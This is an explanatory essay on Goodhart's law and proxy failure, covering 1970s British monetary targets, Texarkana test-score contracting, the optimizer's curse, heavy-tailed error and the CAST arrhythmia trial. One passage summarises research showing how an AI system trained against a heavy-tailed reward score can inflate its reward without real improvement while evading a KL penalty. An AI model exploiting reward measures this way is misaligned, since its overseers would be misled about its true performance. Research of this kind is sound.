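# Goodhart's law and the scientific method: is optimising a measure an inherent limit of science?

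## What Goodhart's law says and why it matters for science

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking the thing it stands for once people or machines work to raise it. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British monetary economist who made the remark, half as a joke, at a conference in Sydney in 1975. The best-known wording comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." People first applied the law to central banking and have since applied it to schools, hospitals, police work and the training of AI systems. Scientists also use measures to choose hypotheses, instruments and people, which raises the question of whether the law marks a limit of the scientific method itself.

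Around 1970, the schools of Texarkana, on the border between Texas and Arkansas, tried a performance contract. Under such a contract, a school district hires a company to teach a selected group of students and pays it according to their measured achievement (Hall and Stucker, *Performance Contracting in Education*, 1971). Nearly 100 districts tried the idea in reading and mathematics. The Texarkana contractors used teaching machines and individual lessons for children who had fallen behind, and their fee depended on how much each child's test score rose. They turned out to be teaching the answers to specific questions on the final test. Most people found this scandalous, but the American social psychologist Donald Campbell notes in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the contractors had a defence, since the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test and they had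 achieved it.

The *target* is what people actually want to know or bring about, in this case children who can read and do arithmetic. The *measure* is the observable quantity used to judge progress towards it, here the test score. A measure is a *proxy* when it stands in for a target that nobody can observe or write down in full. Reading ability is such a target, since any test samples only part of it. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly people select or change their options to raise the measure. Campbell thought that achievement tests may well be a good guide to schooling when teachers aim at general competence. Paying by test score raised the pressure and led to *proxy failure*, in which raising the measure stopped improving the target or made it worse.

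One can raise a score by choosing among things that already exist, as a district does when it compares ten reading programmes and buys the one with the best results, or by changing the things being scored, as a contractor does by drilling children on the test questions. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) gives an example of each. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but among very tall people the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest few. A coach who picks by height will therefore miss some of the best players, even though nobody has cheated or changed in response to the measure. In the second example, a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and announces that part of the grade will depend on the number of questions asked. Students then ask more questions, many of which get in the way of learning.

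### Money in Britain, 1971 to 1974

Goodhart came to the Bank of England in 1968 on a two-year secondment from the London School of Economics. In his career memoir, *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997), he recalls that he was effectively the only person there who knew the new monetary theory well. The theory's champions, the monetarists around Milton Friedman, disagreed with the Bank's economists mainly about whether the demand for money, meaning how much money people and firms want to hold, could be predicted from incomes, prices and interest rates. If it can, a central bank can conduct policy through interest rates alone, because it knows roughly how much less money people will hold when rates go up.

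The Bank asked Goodhart to find out. In 1970 Goodhart and Crockett, in *The importance of money*, reported a relation that looked quite stable for M1, a narrow measure of money, and for £M3, a broad one that also included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank preferred £M3, largely because it could trace movements in it back to lending. The following year, partly because of these results, the authorities dropped their ceilings on bank lending and relied on interest rates instead. The historian Duncan Needham found, in *Britain's Money Supply Experiment, 1971-73*, that the Bank and the Treasury were by then also following unpublished objectives for the money supply.

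The relation broke within two years. In a 1974 Bank research paper, *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, Hacche fitted equations to quarterly figures from late 1963 to autumn 1971 and used them to predict the next ten quarters. The predictions for M3 were too low in nine of the ten quarters. In eight of those nine, the error was more than twice the equation's standard error, which should happen about one time in twenty if the old relation still holds. The predictions for companies' holdings of broad money were even worse, with an error of over 11 per cent in the third quarter of 1973. M1, which the Bank had not preferred, stayed more or less in line with its predictions, and only two of its ten errors were more than twice the standard error.

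Hacche attributes this to the reform's effect on the banks. Freed from the ceilings and from their old agreement on interest rates, they began bidding against one another for large deposits, and broad money became more attractive to hold than at any time in the data. When he added the interest rate on the new kind of deposit to his equations, the figures for companies and for the total became easier to explain. Goodhart recalls that the bidding went so far that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money straight back. The stable relation of the 1960s was real, but it depended on a set of rules, and the policy that relied on the relation also removed those rules.

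Gaming, in the Texarkana sense, had little to do with this. The banks of 1972 wanted deposits, and Britain did not publish a target for its money supply until 1976. People usually tell the story as one of gaming, though. Radix UK's *Big data*, for instance, describes bankers adjusting their work to please their superiors and hit a target.

Goodhart noticed that between 1972 and 1974 equations of this sort became unreliable in most of the developed world, and that the worst failure almost always involved the aggregate that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. He based a jocular footnote for the Sydney conference on this. The pattern is thin evidence, and he has never claimed otherwise. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a short account of the law, he mentions the oil shock, the property boom and bust and the swings in interest rates of those years, any of which might have upset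 the equations. He also says that each country tended to choose the aggregate with the most stable record up to that date. This may explain part of the pattern, because the most stable of several records probably owes something to luck, which does not carry over to later years. The episode does not separate the effect of choosing an aggregate this way from the effect of the central banks' changes in policy.

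They kept trying, and Argy, Brennan and Stevens found that by the late 1970s all seven of the largest Western economies had set targets for a monetary aggregate. Most of the countries in their review later switched to a different aggregate, and two abandoned targets altogether.

### Four wordings

Goodhart's sentence, which he reprinted in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), was about a relation between quantities. Campbell had reached a similar idea through evaluating social programmes. Keith Hoskin applied Goodhart's remark outside economics in a 1996 chapter on the history of accountability, and Strathern drew on Hoskin a year later. The four versions do not all make the same claim.

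| Author | Setting | What goes wrong | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell, 1976 | Social programmes | The indicator comes under "corruption pressures" and distorts the process it monitors | The more people use it for decisions |
| Goodhart, 1975 | Monetary policy | An "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" | Once someone leans on it for control |
| Hoskin, 1996 | Accountability | The measure turns into "a bad measure" | Whenever it becomes a target |
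| Strathern, 1997 | University audit | The measure "ceases to be a good measure" | When it becomes a target |

Texarkana illustrates both halves of Campbell's law, because the scores no longer measured how much the children knew and the teaching had also got worse. In Manheim's reading, Campbell described participants who learn to exploit a metric, whereas Goodhart described an inference that fails when the rules change. (Goodhart sees in his law the core of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people adjust their behaviour when policy changes.) Both men qualified their claims. Campbell called his laws pessimistic, vouched for them only in the United States and made the damage a matter of degree, while Goodhart wrote "tend to". Hoskin and Strathern left out these qualifications, and by 1997 Goodhart had dropped his too when he quoted himself from memory. Hoskin and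 Strathern also use "target" to mean the number people try to hit, which is a measure, not a target, in the terms defined earlier.

The writer Dan Davies thinks that the popular version lost the substance of the law. In *goodhart as epistemologist* he points out that a thermostat both measures and targets temperature, yet temperature remains an excellent measure of what the thermostat is there to control. The number of smallpox infections is likewise a very good guide for anyone trying to eliminate smallpox. A statistical regularity involves two things, such as the money supply and national income, and the trouble in the 1970s came from targeting one in the hope of changing the other. The popular version refers only to a "measure", so it leaves out the second thing and seems to condemn every numerical goal. Davies wrongly gives the monetary aggregate as M0, where Goodhart and Hacche have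 broad money, but his argument does not depend on it. He advises targeting the thing one cares about rather than a convenient proxy, and says that central banks have more or less done this by targeting inflation directly.

Even the original wording may claim too much. *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* quotes the economist Noah Smith, who calls the law obviously false and offers hand-washing as a counterexample. Populations that washed their hands more had less communicable disease. Governments then put pressure on that regularity by promoting hand-washing, and it still holds. The law is therefore wrong if "any" regularity is taken literally. Some regularities survive pressure, presumably because changing one thing causes the other to change, as hand-washing reduces infection.

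Davies's advice is hard to follow because we can seldom measure directly what we care about. Officials who fight smallpox count reports of infection, which somebody has to write. Campbell (1991) warns in *Methods For The Experimenting Society* that even death statistics can be biased, because someone has to classify each death as suicide, murder or natural causes. The thermostat is safe from this kind of distortion partly because nobody in the room gains by distorting its reading.

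That text also bears on a small dispute over who came first. Campbell wrote it in 1971, twenty years before it appeared in print, and in it he already stresses that indicators are likely to change in validity when social decisions depend on them. He presented a version of the 1976 paper in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, more than a year before Goodhart's Sydney paper. Jeffrey Rodamar has argued on such grounds that the credit belongs to Campbell. Manheim agrees that Campbell seems to have been first, though *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says only "arguably". The dates favour Campbell, but he cited a 1956 essay on the harm that performance measures do and 1950s literature on Soviet factory quotas, so the general worry is older than either man's law.

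Manheim and Garrabrant also remark that people have stretched the term so far that its meaning may be unclear. They sort the failures it describes into four mechanisms, which involve chance, extreme values, causation and gaming. *Goodhart's Law*, Parker's glossary entry for researchers interested in open science, defines it even more loosely, as the observation that measuring something inherently changes behaviour. This definition omits both control and the regularity.

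### The question for science

Parker is concerned with the metrics universities use to judge scientists, but Goodhart's law also applies to how scientists judge hypotheses. Researchers can't check directly whether a hypothesis is true, so they rely on evidence, such as how well it fits the data, whether its predictions come out, and how surprising the result would be if chance alone were at work. Evidence is therefore a proxy for truth, and Davies's advice to aim at the thing itself doesn't help, because no one has separate access to the truth. The scientific method also puts pressure on this proxy, because researchers test many hypotheses, keep those with the best support, and adjust theories, instruments and analyses in light of how the results look. Planets don't change their orbits in response to astronomers, whereas British banks changed their business after 1971, so astronomers have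 less to fear than central bankers from failures that depend on such a reaction. But the basketball coach was disappointed without any such reaction. If choosing by evidence is choosing by a proxy, the scientific method may likewise be making evidence a less reliable guide to truth.

Calling this an inherent limit of science could mean that nobody can eliminate proxy failure. However good the evidence and however honest the people, some gap between evidence and truth remains, and the result that looks best will sometimes look best because of that gap. Manheim takes a similar view of metrics in general. He writes that the problem is in some forms "not only common, but unavoidable", though most of his paper is about ways to reduce it.

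The first claim does not imply the stronger claim that optimising a measure always leaves the target worse off than not optimising at all. The coach who picks players by height will pass over some good ones but will still, on average, get a better team than one who picks at random.

Or the claim may be that proxy failure stops science as a whole from getting closer to the truth, because errors pile up faster than researchers can find and correct them. This could be true even if optimising a measure usually helped, provided nobody could tell the harmful cases from the rest. It could also be false even if every measurement had some uncorrectable error. Each claim needs different evidence. One clear case of a proxy that people optimised to good effect would refute the claim of constant harm, but not the other two. Whether science keeps getting closer to the truth depends on how well scientists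 catch their mistakes, which neither a theorem about a single measure nor a scandal in a single field can establish.

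## Why the highest-scoring option disappoints

Selection alone can lead to disappointment, as with the coach who picks basketball players by height. Suppose that each option has a true value V, the target, and that people see only a score U, the measure, which differs from V by an error X:

U = V + X

An option can score highest because its true value is high or because its error is high, and usually both are fairly high. Choosing by score therefore favours errors that raise the score, so the top-scoring option disappoints. This is regressional failure, which Manheim and Garrabrant consider the most fundamental of their four mechanisms. They write that "it cannot be avoided".

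The size of the disappointment is easiest to work out when V and X are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If we count everything as a deviation from the average, an option with score u has an expected true value of

E[V | U = u] = u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X))

where var stands for the variance, the square of the standard deviation. To see why, call the fraction b and look at the quantity V − bU. The covariance of V and U is var(V), because the error is independent of V, and the variance of U is var(V) + var(X). If b is the first divided by the second, V − bU has no correlation with U. Between normal variables, no correlation means independence, so V − bU averages zero whatever the score is, and V must average bu. The fraction b is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences.

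Suppose V and X each have a variance of 1, so b is one half, and we choose the option with the highest score.

| Number of options | Top score | Real part | Error | True value of the best option available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Anyone who takes the score of 4.6 at face value will get half of what they expected, but they will still have chosen well. A true value of 2.3 is in roughly the top 1 per cent, and the winner of the 1,000 has only about a one in a thousand chance of being worse than average. Searching a larger pool increases both the disappointment and the true value of the winner.

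Strathern's wording, that the measure "ceases to be a good measure", is nevertheless correct here in one sense. Options that pass a very high cut-off have similar scores, and the small differences between them tell us little about which option is better. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove that with normal distributions, the correlation between measure and target among these options falls towards zero as the cut-off rises. But their average target value keeps rising without limit as long as the target varies more than the error does, a case the paper calls "benign". A falling correlation is therefore poor evidence that optimisation has started to do harm.

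### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, a name from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). Suppose a company estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero, the company will on average get less than it expected. In the paper's simplest example, three projects all have a true value of zero, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of it error. With ten projects, it averages 1.54.

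In *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim gives a short proof that does not need normal distributions. The chosen project has an estimate at least as high as the truly best project's and a true value no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. The best project's overestimate averages zero, since nobody picked that project for its estimate. The chosen project's average overestimate therefore cannot be negative, and it is positive if errors ever lead the company to choose a worse project.

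This matters less when the options' true values are further apart. If the true values of three projects are spaced one standard deviation of the estimation error apart, the company picks the best one 73 per cent of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.54 standard deviations on average. At a spacing of three standard deviations, the figures are 98 per cent and 0.07. (The 2006 paper gave much smaller overestimates, 0.22 in the first case, because of a mistake in the simulation. Smith and Winkler corrected the figures in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) after a reader pointed out the mistake.) Shared errors also reduce the problem. Several plans for developing one oil field may all rely on the same estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks better than it is, but no plan gains an advantage over the others.

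The statistician Andrew Gelman and two colleagues had independently reached much the same result. In *The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026), he stresses that the "curse" is an over-optimistic forecast and does not mean that the decision was bad. He also agrees with a reader that the winner's curse has a similar mathematical structure. When builders bid for a contract, each estimates the cost of the work, and the lowest bidder has probably underestimated it. That builder may well lose money, even if the estimates are right on average.

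Overfitting is another case of the same selection effect. Fitting a statistical model means adjusting its parameters until it matches the data, and each setting of the parameters counts as one option. The measure is the fit to the data at hand, and the target is accuracy on new data. A curve with ten adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through any ten points, however much of their position is due to chance, so its perfect fit is no evidence that it will predict an eleventh. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) treat overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law for this reason, though they admit that their analysis doesn't fully explain it. Large neural networks can fit their training data perfectly and still predict new data well. In some of them, the error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the fit improves, so one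 can't reliably predict how much a search will overfit from the number of options.

Scientists who test many treatments and report the one with the largest effect are in the same position as the company, which is one reason published effects tend to be inflated.

### Correcting the estimate

Once we know the fraction b, we can correct the estimates by multiplying by it. Smith and Winkler recommend starting with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the true values before any estimates come in, and describing how accurate the estimates are. Bayes' rule then combines the two, and the options are ranked by the result. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls every estimate towards the prior average, with the unreliable ones pulled furthest. Even unbiased estimates need this correction. "Unbiased" means that the errors cancel out on average for a given true value, but the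 person choosing knows only the score, and the errors don't cancel out among options with the same high score.

If all the estimates are equally reliable, shrinkage multiplies them by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged. It changes the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. The blogger titotal shows this in *The best cause will disappoint you* with an imaginary charity evaluator. The charities' true effects average zero, with a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The estimates for 15 "grounded" charities have errors with a standard deviation of 50, and those for 15 "speculative" charities have errors with a standard deviation of 200. The speculative charities are no better on average, yet one of them came top in 93 per cent of the simulations, usually wrongly.

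The best-looking speculative charity has an estimate of about 390 lives on average, but b = 0.2, so by the formula only about 78 of those lives are real. The best-looking grounded charity has an estimate of only about 190, but b = 0.8, so about 155 are real. Ignoring the speculative charities would have saved nearly twice as many lives as picking the highest estimate. When titotal shrank each estimate by its own factor, the evaluator picked a grounded charity 90 per cent of the time and was right in 75 per cent of cases, up from about 30 per cent.

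In the simulation, titotal knew both standard deviations because he had chosen them. A real evaluator sees only the estimates, which mix true differences with errors. Partly for this reason, GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, makes no explicit correction for the curse. It does discount some weakly supported results, and it multiplies the measured benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13 because the evidence for that benefit comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment. As titotal notes, any correction adds new guesses, which may also be wrong.

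Underestimating the error variance leaves some of the curse in place. Suppose that in the example with 1,000 options an analyst thinks the error variance is 0.25 when it is really 1. The analyst will multiply the top score by 0.8 instead of 0.5, and will expect a true value of 3.7 but get 2.3.

Abram Demski once held that Bayesian reasoning defeats regressional failure, but he withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (Demski, 2019). Shrinkage removes predictable disappointment only if the prior is right. He argues that we really want calibration, meaning that nobody could improve the estimates by systematically moving them up or down. Bayes' rule alone doesn't guarantee this. The usual guarantees need realizability, the assumption that at least one of the hypotheses considered is exactly true. If the analyst in the last paragraph has ruled out every error variance except 0.25, no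 number of disappointments will change his mind, whereas someone who keeps a record of past disappointments would soon learn to discount by more. Such a record is less helpful for extremely high scores, because there are few past cases to learn from.

Demski's second argument concerns uncertainty about the target itself. Maximising a probability-weighted average of several candidate definitions may withstand more pressure than maximising one, but he sees no reason to think it will withstand unlimited pressure, because an average of somewhat wrong measures is also somewhat wrong. An option can have the highest average by scoring well on most of the wrong definitions while scoring terribly on the right one. In the worst case, the right definition needs more than half the weight to be sure of having any influence. Stuart Armstrong, whose proposals Demski was answering, replied that this worst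 case assumes a target roughly proportional to resources. He argued that the losses will probably be limited if the true target falls steeply whenever something vital is missing. Demski agreed that some further assumption is needed but was not sure that it should be about resources.

Demski's first objection is manageable for someone who ranks drugs or charities year after year and follows up the winners, because the follow-ups show how much to discount the top scores. It is more serious for a single choice from an enormous number of options. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, coined the term *Goodhart's curse* for the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law. A powerful optimiser will tend to find the options where the measure most overstates the target, even if the measure is right on average. The same search will also find the options where the prior is most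 wrong.

### When very large errors are common

According to the page that introduced Goodhart's curse, nobody had yet convincingly written out the exact conditions under which it applies. Thomas and Kwa (2023) quote this in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* and offer a partial answer, which depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Extreme values become rare very quickly under a normal distribution. Fewer than 1 per cent of values that are at least 4 standard deviations above the mean reach 5. A very high score is therefore more likely to combine a fairly high true value with a fairly high error than to come from an extreme value of either. An error is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Once such an error is large, it can easily be larger still, so the most likely source of a very high score may be an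 enormous error on an ordinary option.

For example, a laboratory screens a huge number of compounds, one in ten of which works. Compounds that work have a true value of 1, and the rest have a true value of 0. The laboratory's test adds an independent error with a variance of 1 to each value, and the laboratory keeps every compound that scores above some cut-off. The table gives the share of kept compounds that work, first with normal errors and then with heavy-tailed errors from Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same variance.

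| Cut-off | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 26% | 38% |
| 2 | 44% | 33% |
| 3 | 65% | 25% |
| 5 | 92% | 17% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 13% |

To pass a cut-off of 5, a working compound needs an error above 4 and a dud needs one above 5. With normal errors, the first is about 110 times as likely as the second. With heavy-tailed errors it is only 1.9 times as likely, so passing the test is weak evidence that a compound works. The laboratory then does best with a cut-off of about 1.25, which about 9 per cent of compounds pass and which gives a success rate of 39 per cent. Any stricter selection throws away part of that gain. (The same cut-off is a stricter test when errors are normal, but this is not the explanation. At a cut-off of 5, about one compound in 570 passes under heavy-tailed error. If the laboratory kept the same small share under normal error,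 about 70 per cent would work.)

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both columns for a target and an error that are independent. In the first, the error is light-tailed in a strict sense: the chance of exceeding t + 1, divided by the chance of exceeding t, shrinks to zero as t grows. If the target has no upper limit, its average among the selected options then rises without limit as the cut-off rises. In the second, the error is heavy-tailed (strictly, subexponential, which is a slightly stronger property), and its tail is heavier than the target's by more than a certain margin. As the cut-off rises, the average target among the selected options then falls back to the average of all options. By "catastrophic", the paper means only that the strictest selection does no better than a random pick.

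Their paper also considers how AI developers often train a system to earn a high score while penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour. This penalty does not prevent trouble when the score is heavy-tailed. By producing an answer with an enormous scoring error only slightly more often than before, a system can raise its average score by any amount, even though the true value of its answers need not improve at all. The standard measure of how far its behaviour has moved stays close to zero, so the penalty is small.

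El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the same equation through the correlation between measure and target among the top-scoring options. If that correlation goes to zero, they speak of a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless. If it turns negative, they speak of a strong one, under which further optimisation does harm. (Majka and El-Mhamdi later used the two words slightly differently, according to what happens to the average target.)

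When the target is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution, the average target rises and then stays exactly flat. The exponential distribution is on the border between light and heavy tails. When the error follows a power law, where each doubling of its size divides its probability by a roughly constant factor, the average target rises, then drops sharply and returns to where it began, and the correlation turns negative during the fall.

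When target and error both follow power laws, the result depends on which has the heavier tail. If the target does, the correlation among the top options rises towards 1, so the measure becomes more reliable as selection gets stricter. A very high score is therefore probably genuine when a few ideas are worth vastly more than the rest and the errors in judging them are modest. If the error's tail is much heavier, the measure eventually becomes misleading. For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest as a rule of thumb that a measure with a correlation of 0.9 with the target can safely be used to pick roughly the top half, but that picking the top 1 per cent needs a correlation of 0.99995. This is too strict as general advice, because in one of their own examples with two power laws, the harm begins only at around one option in four million, and normally distributed errors never cause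 it.

Ordinary checks do not easily show which kind of error a measurement has. The two errors in the laboratory example have the same variance. If the laboratory retested 100 random compounds under the heavy-tailed error, it would have about an 85 per cent chance of seeing no error above 5, although errors of that size ruin a strict selection.

### When the error depends on the target

If a measure's error is independent of the target, selecting options by their score does at least as well on average as picking at random. A better option is always at least as likely to pass the cut-off as a worse one, so the options that pass are on average at least as good as the whole pool. When the error is heavy-tailed, strict selection may do worse than mild selection, but it still does no worse on average than no selection. Optimising a measure therefore does not always leave the target worse off than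 not optimising at all.

The guarantee no longer holds if the target and the error are not independent, even if every distribution is normal. Let a be the variance of the target, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that, among options scoring above a high cut-off, the average target grows in proportion to the cut-off, with the factor (a + c) / (a + b + 2c). They assume that a is larger than b, which keeps the factor positive. Without that assumption it can be negative. If a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, the factor is −0.25, so true value falls on average by a quarter of a point for each extra point of score. This might happen if the worst products had the most advertising and buyers judged by reputation.

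Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors average zero for every true value and are never heavy-tailed. True values follow a standard normal distribution. Options with a true value between −1 and 1 get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others get no error. A score of 6 then almost certainly belongs to a mediocre option with a large error, because the chance of an option truly being worth 6 is about one in a billion. As the cut-off rises, the average true value of the selected options goes to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because options near the top of the noisy range need a slightly smaller error to reach the cut-off. Their point that selection stops helping even when errors are unbiased and light-tailed still holds.

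El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a much worse case, in which the error again averages zero and has the same variance for every true value, but has a heavier tail for worse options. As selection becomes stricter, the average true value of the selected options falls without limit. A lighter tail can sometimes be more harmful than a heavier one. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors go with low true values, so stricter selection drives the true value of the selected options towards its minimum. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter.

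El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a less artificial case, in which a program recommends content to a user for 100 rounds and the user's tastes drift towards what they have already seen. The measure predicts the user's satisfaction but underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. The version the measure ranked highest had a predicted satisfaction of 61,099 but a true satisfaction of 986. The best version had a true satisfaction of 56,539. They present this result as suggestive rather than as evidence about real recommendation systems.

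Thomas and Kwa acknowledge that independence rarely holds in practice. Elaborate plans, for instance, tend to have larger effects and are also harder to judge. Kwa and colleagues tested reward models, the programs that score an AI system's answers in training, and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They suspect that dependence also explains why strong optimisation against such models can still give bad results. A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's post doubted that the error should be modelled as random noise at all. Smiling faces are ordinarily a good sign that people are happy, but in a world with far more artificial faces than human ones they would be no evidence of happiness. The relation that made the measure useful would no longer exist, so it would be wrong to treat it as a good measure with some noise added.

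## Three further ways a measure fails under pressure

The smiling faces are an example of extremal failure, in which a measure tracks the target in the usual range but not at the extreme values that optimisation reaches. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this from regressional failure, where the relation between measure and target stays the same. Their other two mechanisms depend on what people do. In causal failure, measure and target are correlated, but changing the measure does not change the target. In adversarial failure, agents with their own aims raise the measure without serving the target.

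### Extremal failure

A relation can break down at extreme values because people fitted too simple a rule to the cases they had. Suppose that x sacks of fertiliser add x − x²/10 tonnes to a field's harvest, and that a farmer has only tried amounts between zero and one sack. The best straight line through those trials is never wrong by more than 0.02 tonnes, so the farmer has good reason to trust it. For ten sacks, the line predicts nine extra tonnes, but the field yields nothing extra, because the x² term, which was too small to notice in the trials, now cancels the whole gain.

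Sometimes a different process takes over at the extremes. Height helps in basketball, but *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017), the post that introduced the four mechanisms, gives the example of Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record. He grew to 2.72 metres because of a disorder of the pituitary gland, needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. The causal diagram changes between the usual range and the extreme:

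- Usual range: height → longer reach → better play
- Wadlow: pituitary disorder → extreme height → trouble walking → worse play

Instruments can fail in the same way. Manheim and Garrabrant mention that wind gauges may read too low in winds stronger than they were built for, so the damage can be worse than you would expect from the highest readings.

Garrabrant also describes a correlation that holds for almost every option but still misleads a thorough search. In this case, the measure U and the target V are correlated, and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Some limit rules out every option for which U² + V² is above a fixed number. If the correlation is 0.8 and the fixed number is 25, the limit excludes only about one option in 5,000, so ordinary data would hardly reveal it. The table shows the effect at high scores.

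| Score | Average true value of options with that score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.4 |
| 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 4.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0 |

An option can reach the maximum score of 5 only if its true value is zero, because the limit leaves no room for anything else. Searching about 20,000 options typically finds a top score near 3.7, where true value is highest. Finding a score of 4.5 takes a search through more than 100 million options, so the much larger search ends with a lower true value.

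One can recognise extremal failure by comparing the actual shortfall with the one ordinary data predict. Shrinkage shows how far a top score should fall short if the old relation still holds, and a much larger shortfall suggests that it no longer does. Heavy-tailed error can also cause a large shortfall, but a freak measurement error will usually disappear when the measurement is repeated, while a real extreme such as Wadlow's height will remain.

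### Causal failure

Garrabrant thought that people mostly avoid simple causal failures, and he could think only of silly examples, such as eating caviar to become rich. Manheim and Garrabrant define causal failures more broadly, to include any action that changes the relation between measure and target, even if the person acting understands that relation perfectly. For example, a planner may use an accurate model of the wind in a valley to decide where to put windmills. Enough windmills will slow the wind, and the model will no longer be accurate.

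Medicine has a much more serious example. Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, describe these beats as a risk factor for cardiac death and say that doctors often treated them with drugs. The treatment seemed reasonable because sudden death after a heart attack often results from a chaotic rhythm in the ventricles, an extra beat might set off such a rhythm, and the drugs reduced the number of extra beats. Doctors were using this count as a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, in this case survival.

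Nobody knew whether the drugs saved lives. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a record of the trial that followed, a pilot study of 500 patients had shown that a full trial was feasible, but the pilot was too small to detect an effect on deaths. The full trial began in June 1987 at 27 clinical centres and enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms from them.

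The design ensured that the drugs worked on the measure. Doctors first looked for a drug among encainide, flecainide and moricizine that suppressed each patient's extra beats, and checked the result with a portable heart recorder. By the end of March 1989 they had enrolled 2,309 patients and suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. The investigators randomly assigned only these patients to an active drug or a placebo, without patients or doctors knowing which.

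After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on the matching placebos. The investigators reported this in *Preliminary report* (1989) and stopped using both drugs in the trial. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) summarises the final count, which was slightly higher in both groups.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
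|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, call the early results especially surprising because the patients began with only a moderate risk of dying from arrhythmia. Watching for side effects would have given little warning, since non-fatal problems such as fainting were about equally common in both groups.

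A causal diagram that fits these results has four arrows:

- damaged heart → extra beats
- damaged heart → death
- drug → fewer extra beats
- drug → death, by a route that Echt and colleagues could not identify

The first two arrows explain why extra beats predicted death. If they were the only arrows, suppressing the beats would have made no difference to survival. The death rate more than doubled, so the drugs must have done harm in some other way. The results for these two drugs don't prove that extra beats are harmless, because the drugs' harm may have outweighed a small benefit from suppressing them. The trial continued with moricizine, and according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), the investigators changed the entry rules to recruit patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*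 (2010) concludes that suppressing mild arrhythmias after a heart attack does not improve survival, and that doctors should give up treatments designed only to suppress them.

The measure failed when doctors used drugs to lower it. This didn't require cheating, since the drugs did reduce the number of extra beats and the doctors who prescribed them wanted their patients to live. It didn't require extreme values either, since a healthy heart normally has few extra beats. Garrabrant's test for causal failure is whether the problem disappears when people only select for a good score and do nothing to produce it. An insurer choosing among untreated heart patients could have used extra beats fairly well to predict survival, because patients with fewer of them tended to live longer. Randomised trials can reveal this kind of failure because researchers change the measure in one group and compare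 that group with a similar one in which they don't.

*Reductionism and proxy failure* (2024), a commentary in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, argues that a similar problem affects the search for new drugs. In phenotypic drug discovery, researchers test compounds on cells or animals and look for an improvement in the signs of disease. In target-based discovery, they choose a single molecule, usually a protein, that they believe plays a part in the disease, and look for compounds that act on it. The field calls this molecule the "target", but in Goodhart's terms the target is the patient's health, and a compound's effect on the molecule is a measure. According to the commentary, researchers gradually stop observing the thing they set out to study and optimise its lower-level components, which then become a poorer guide to it.

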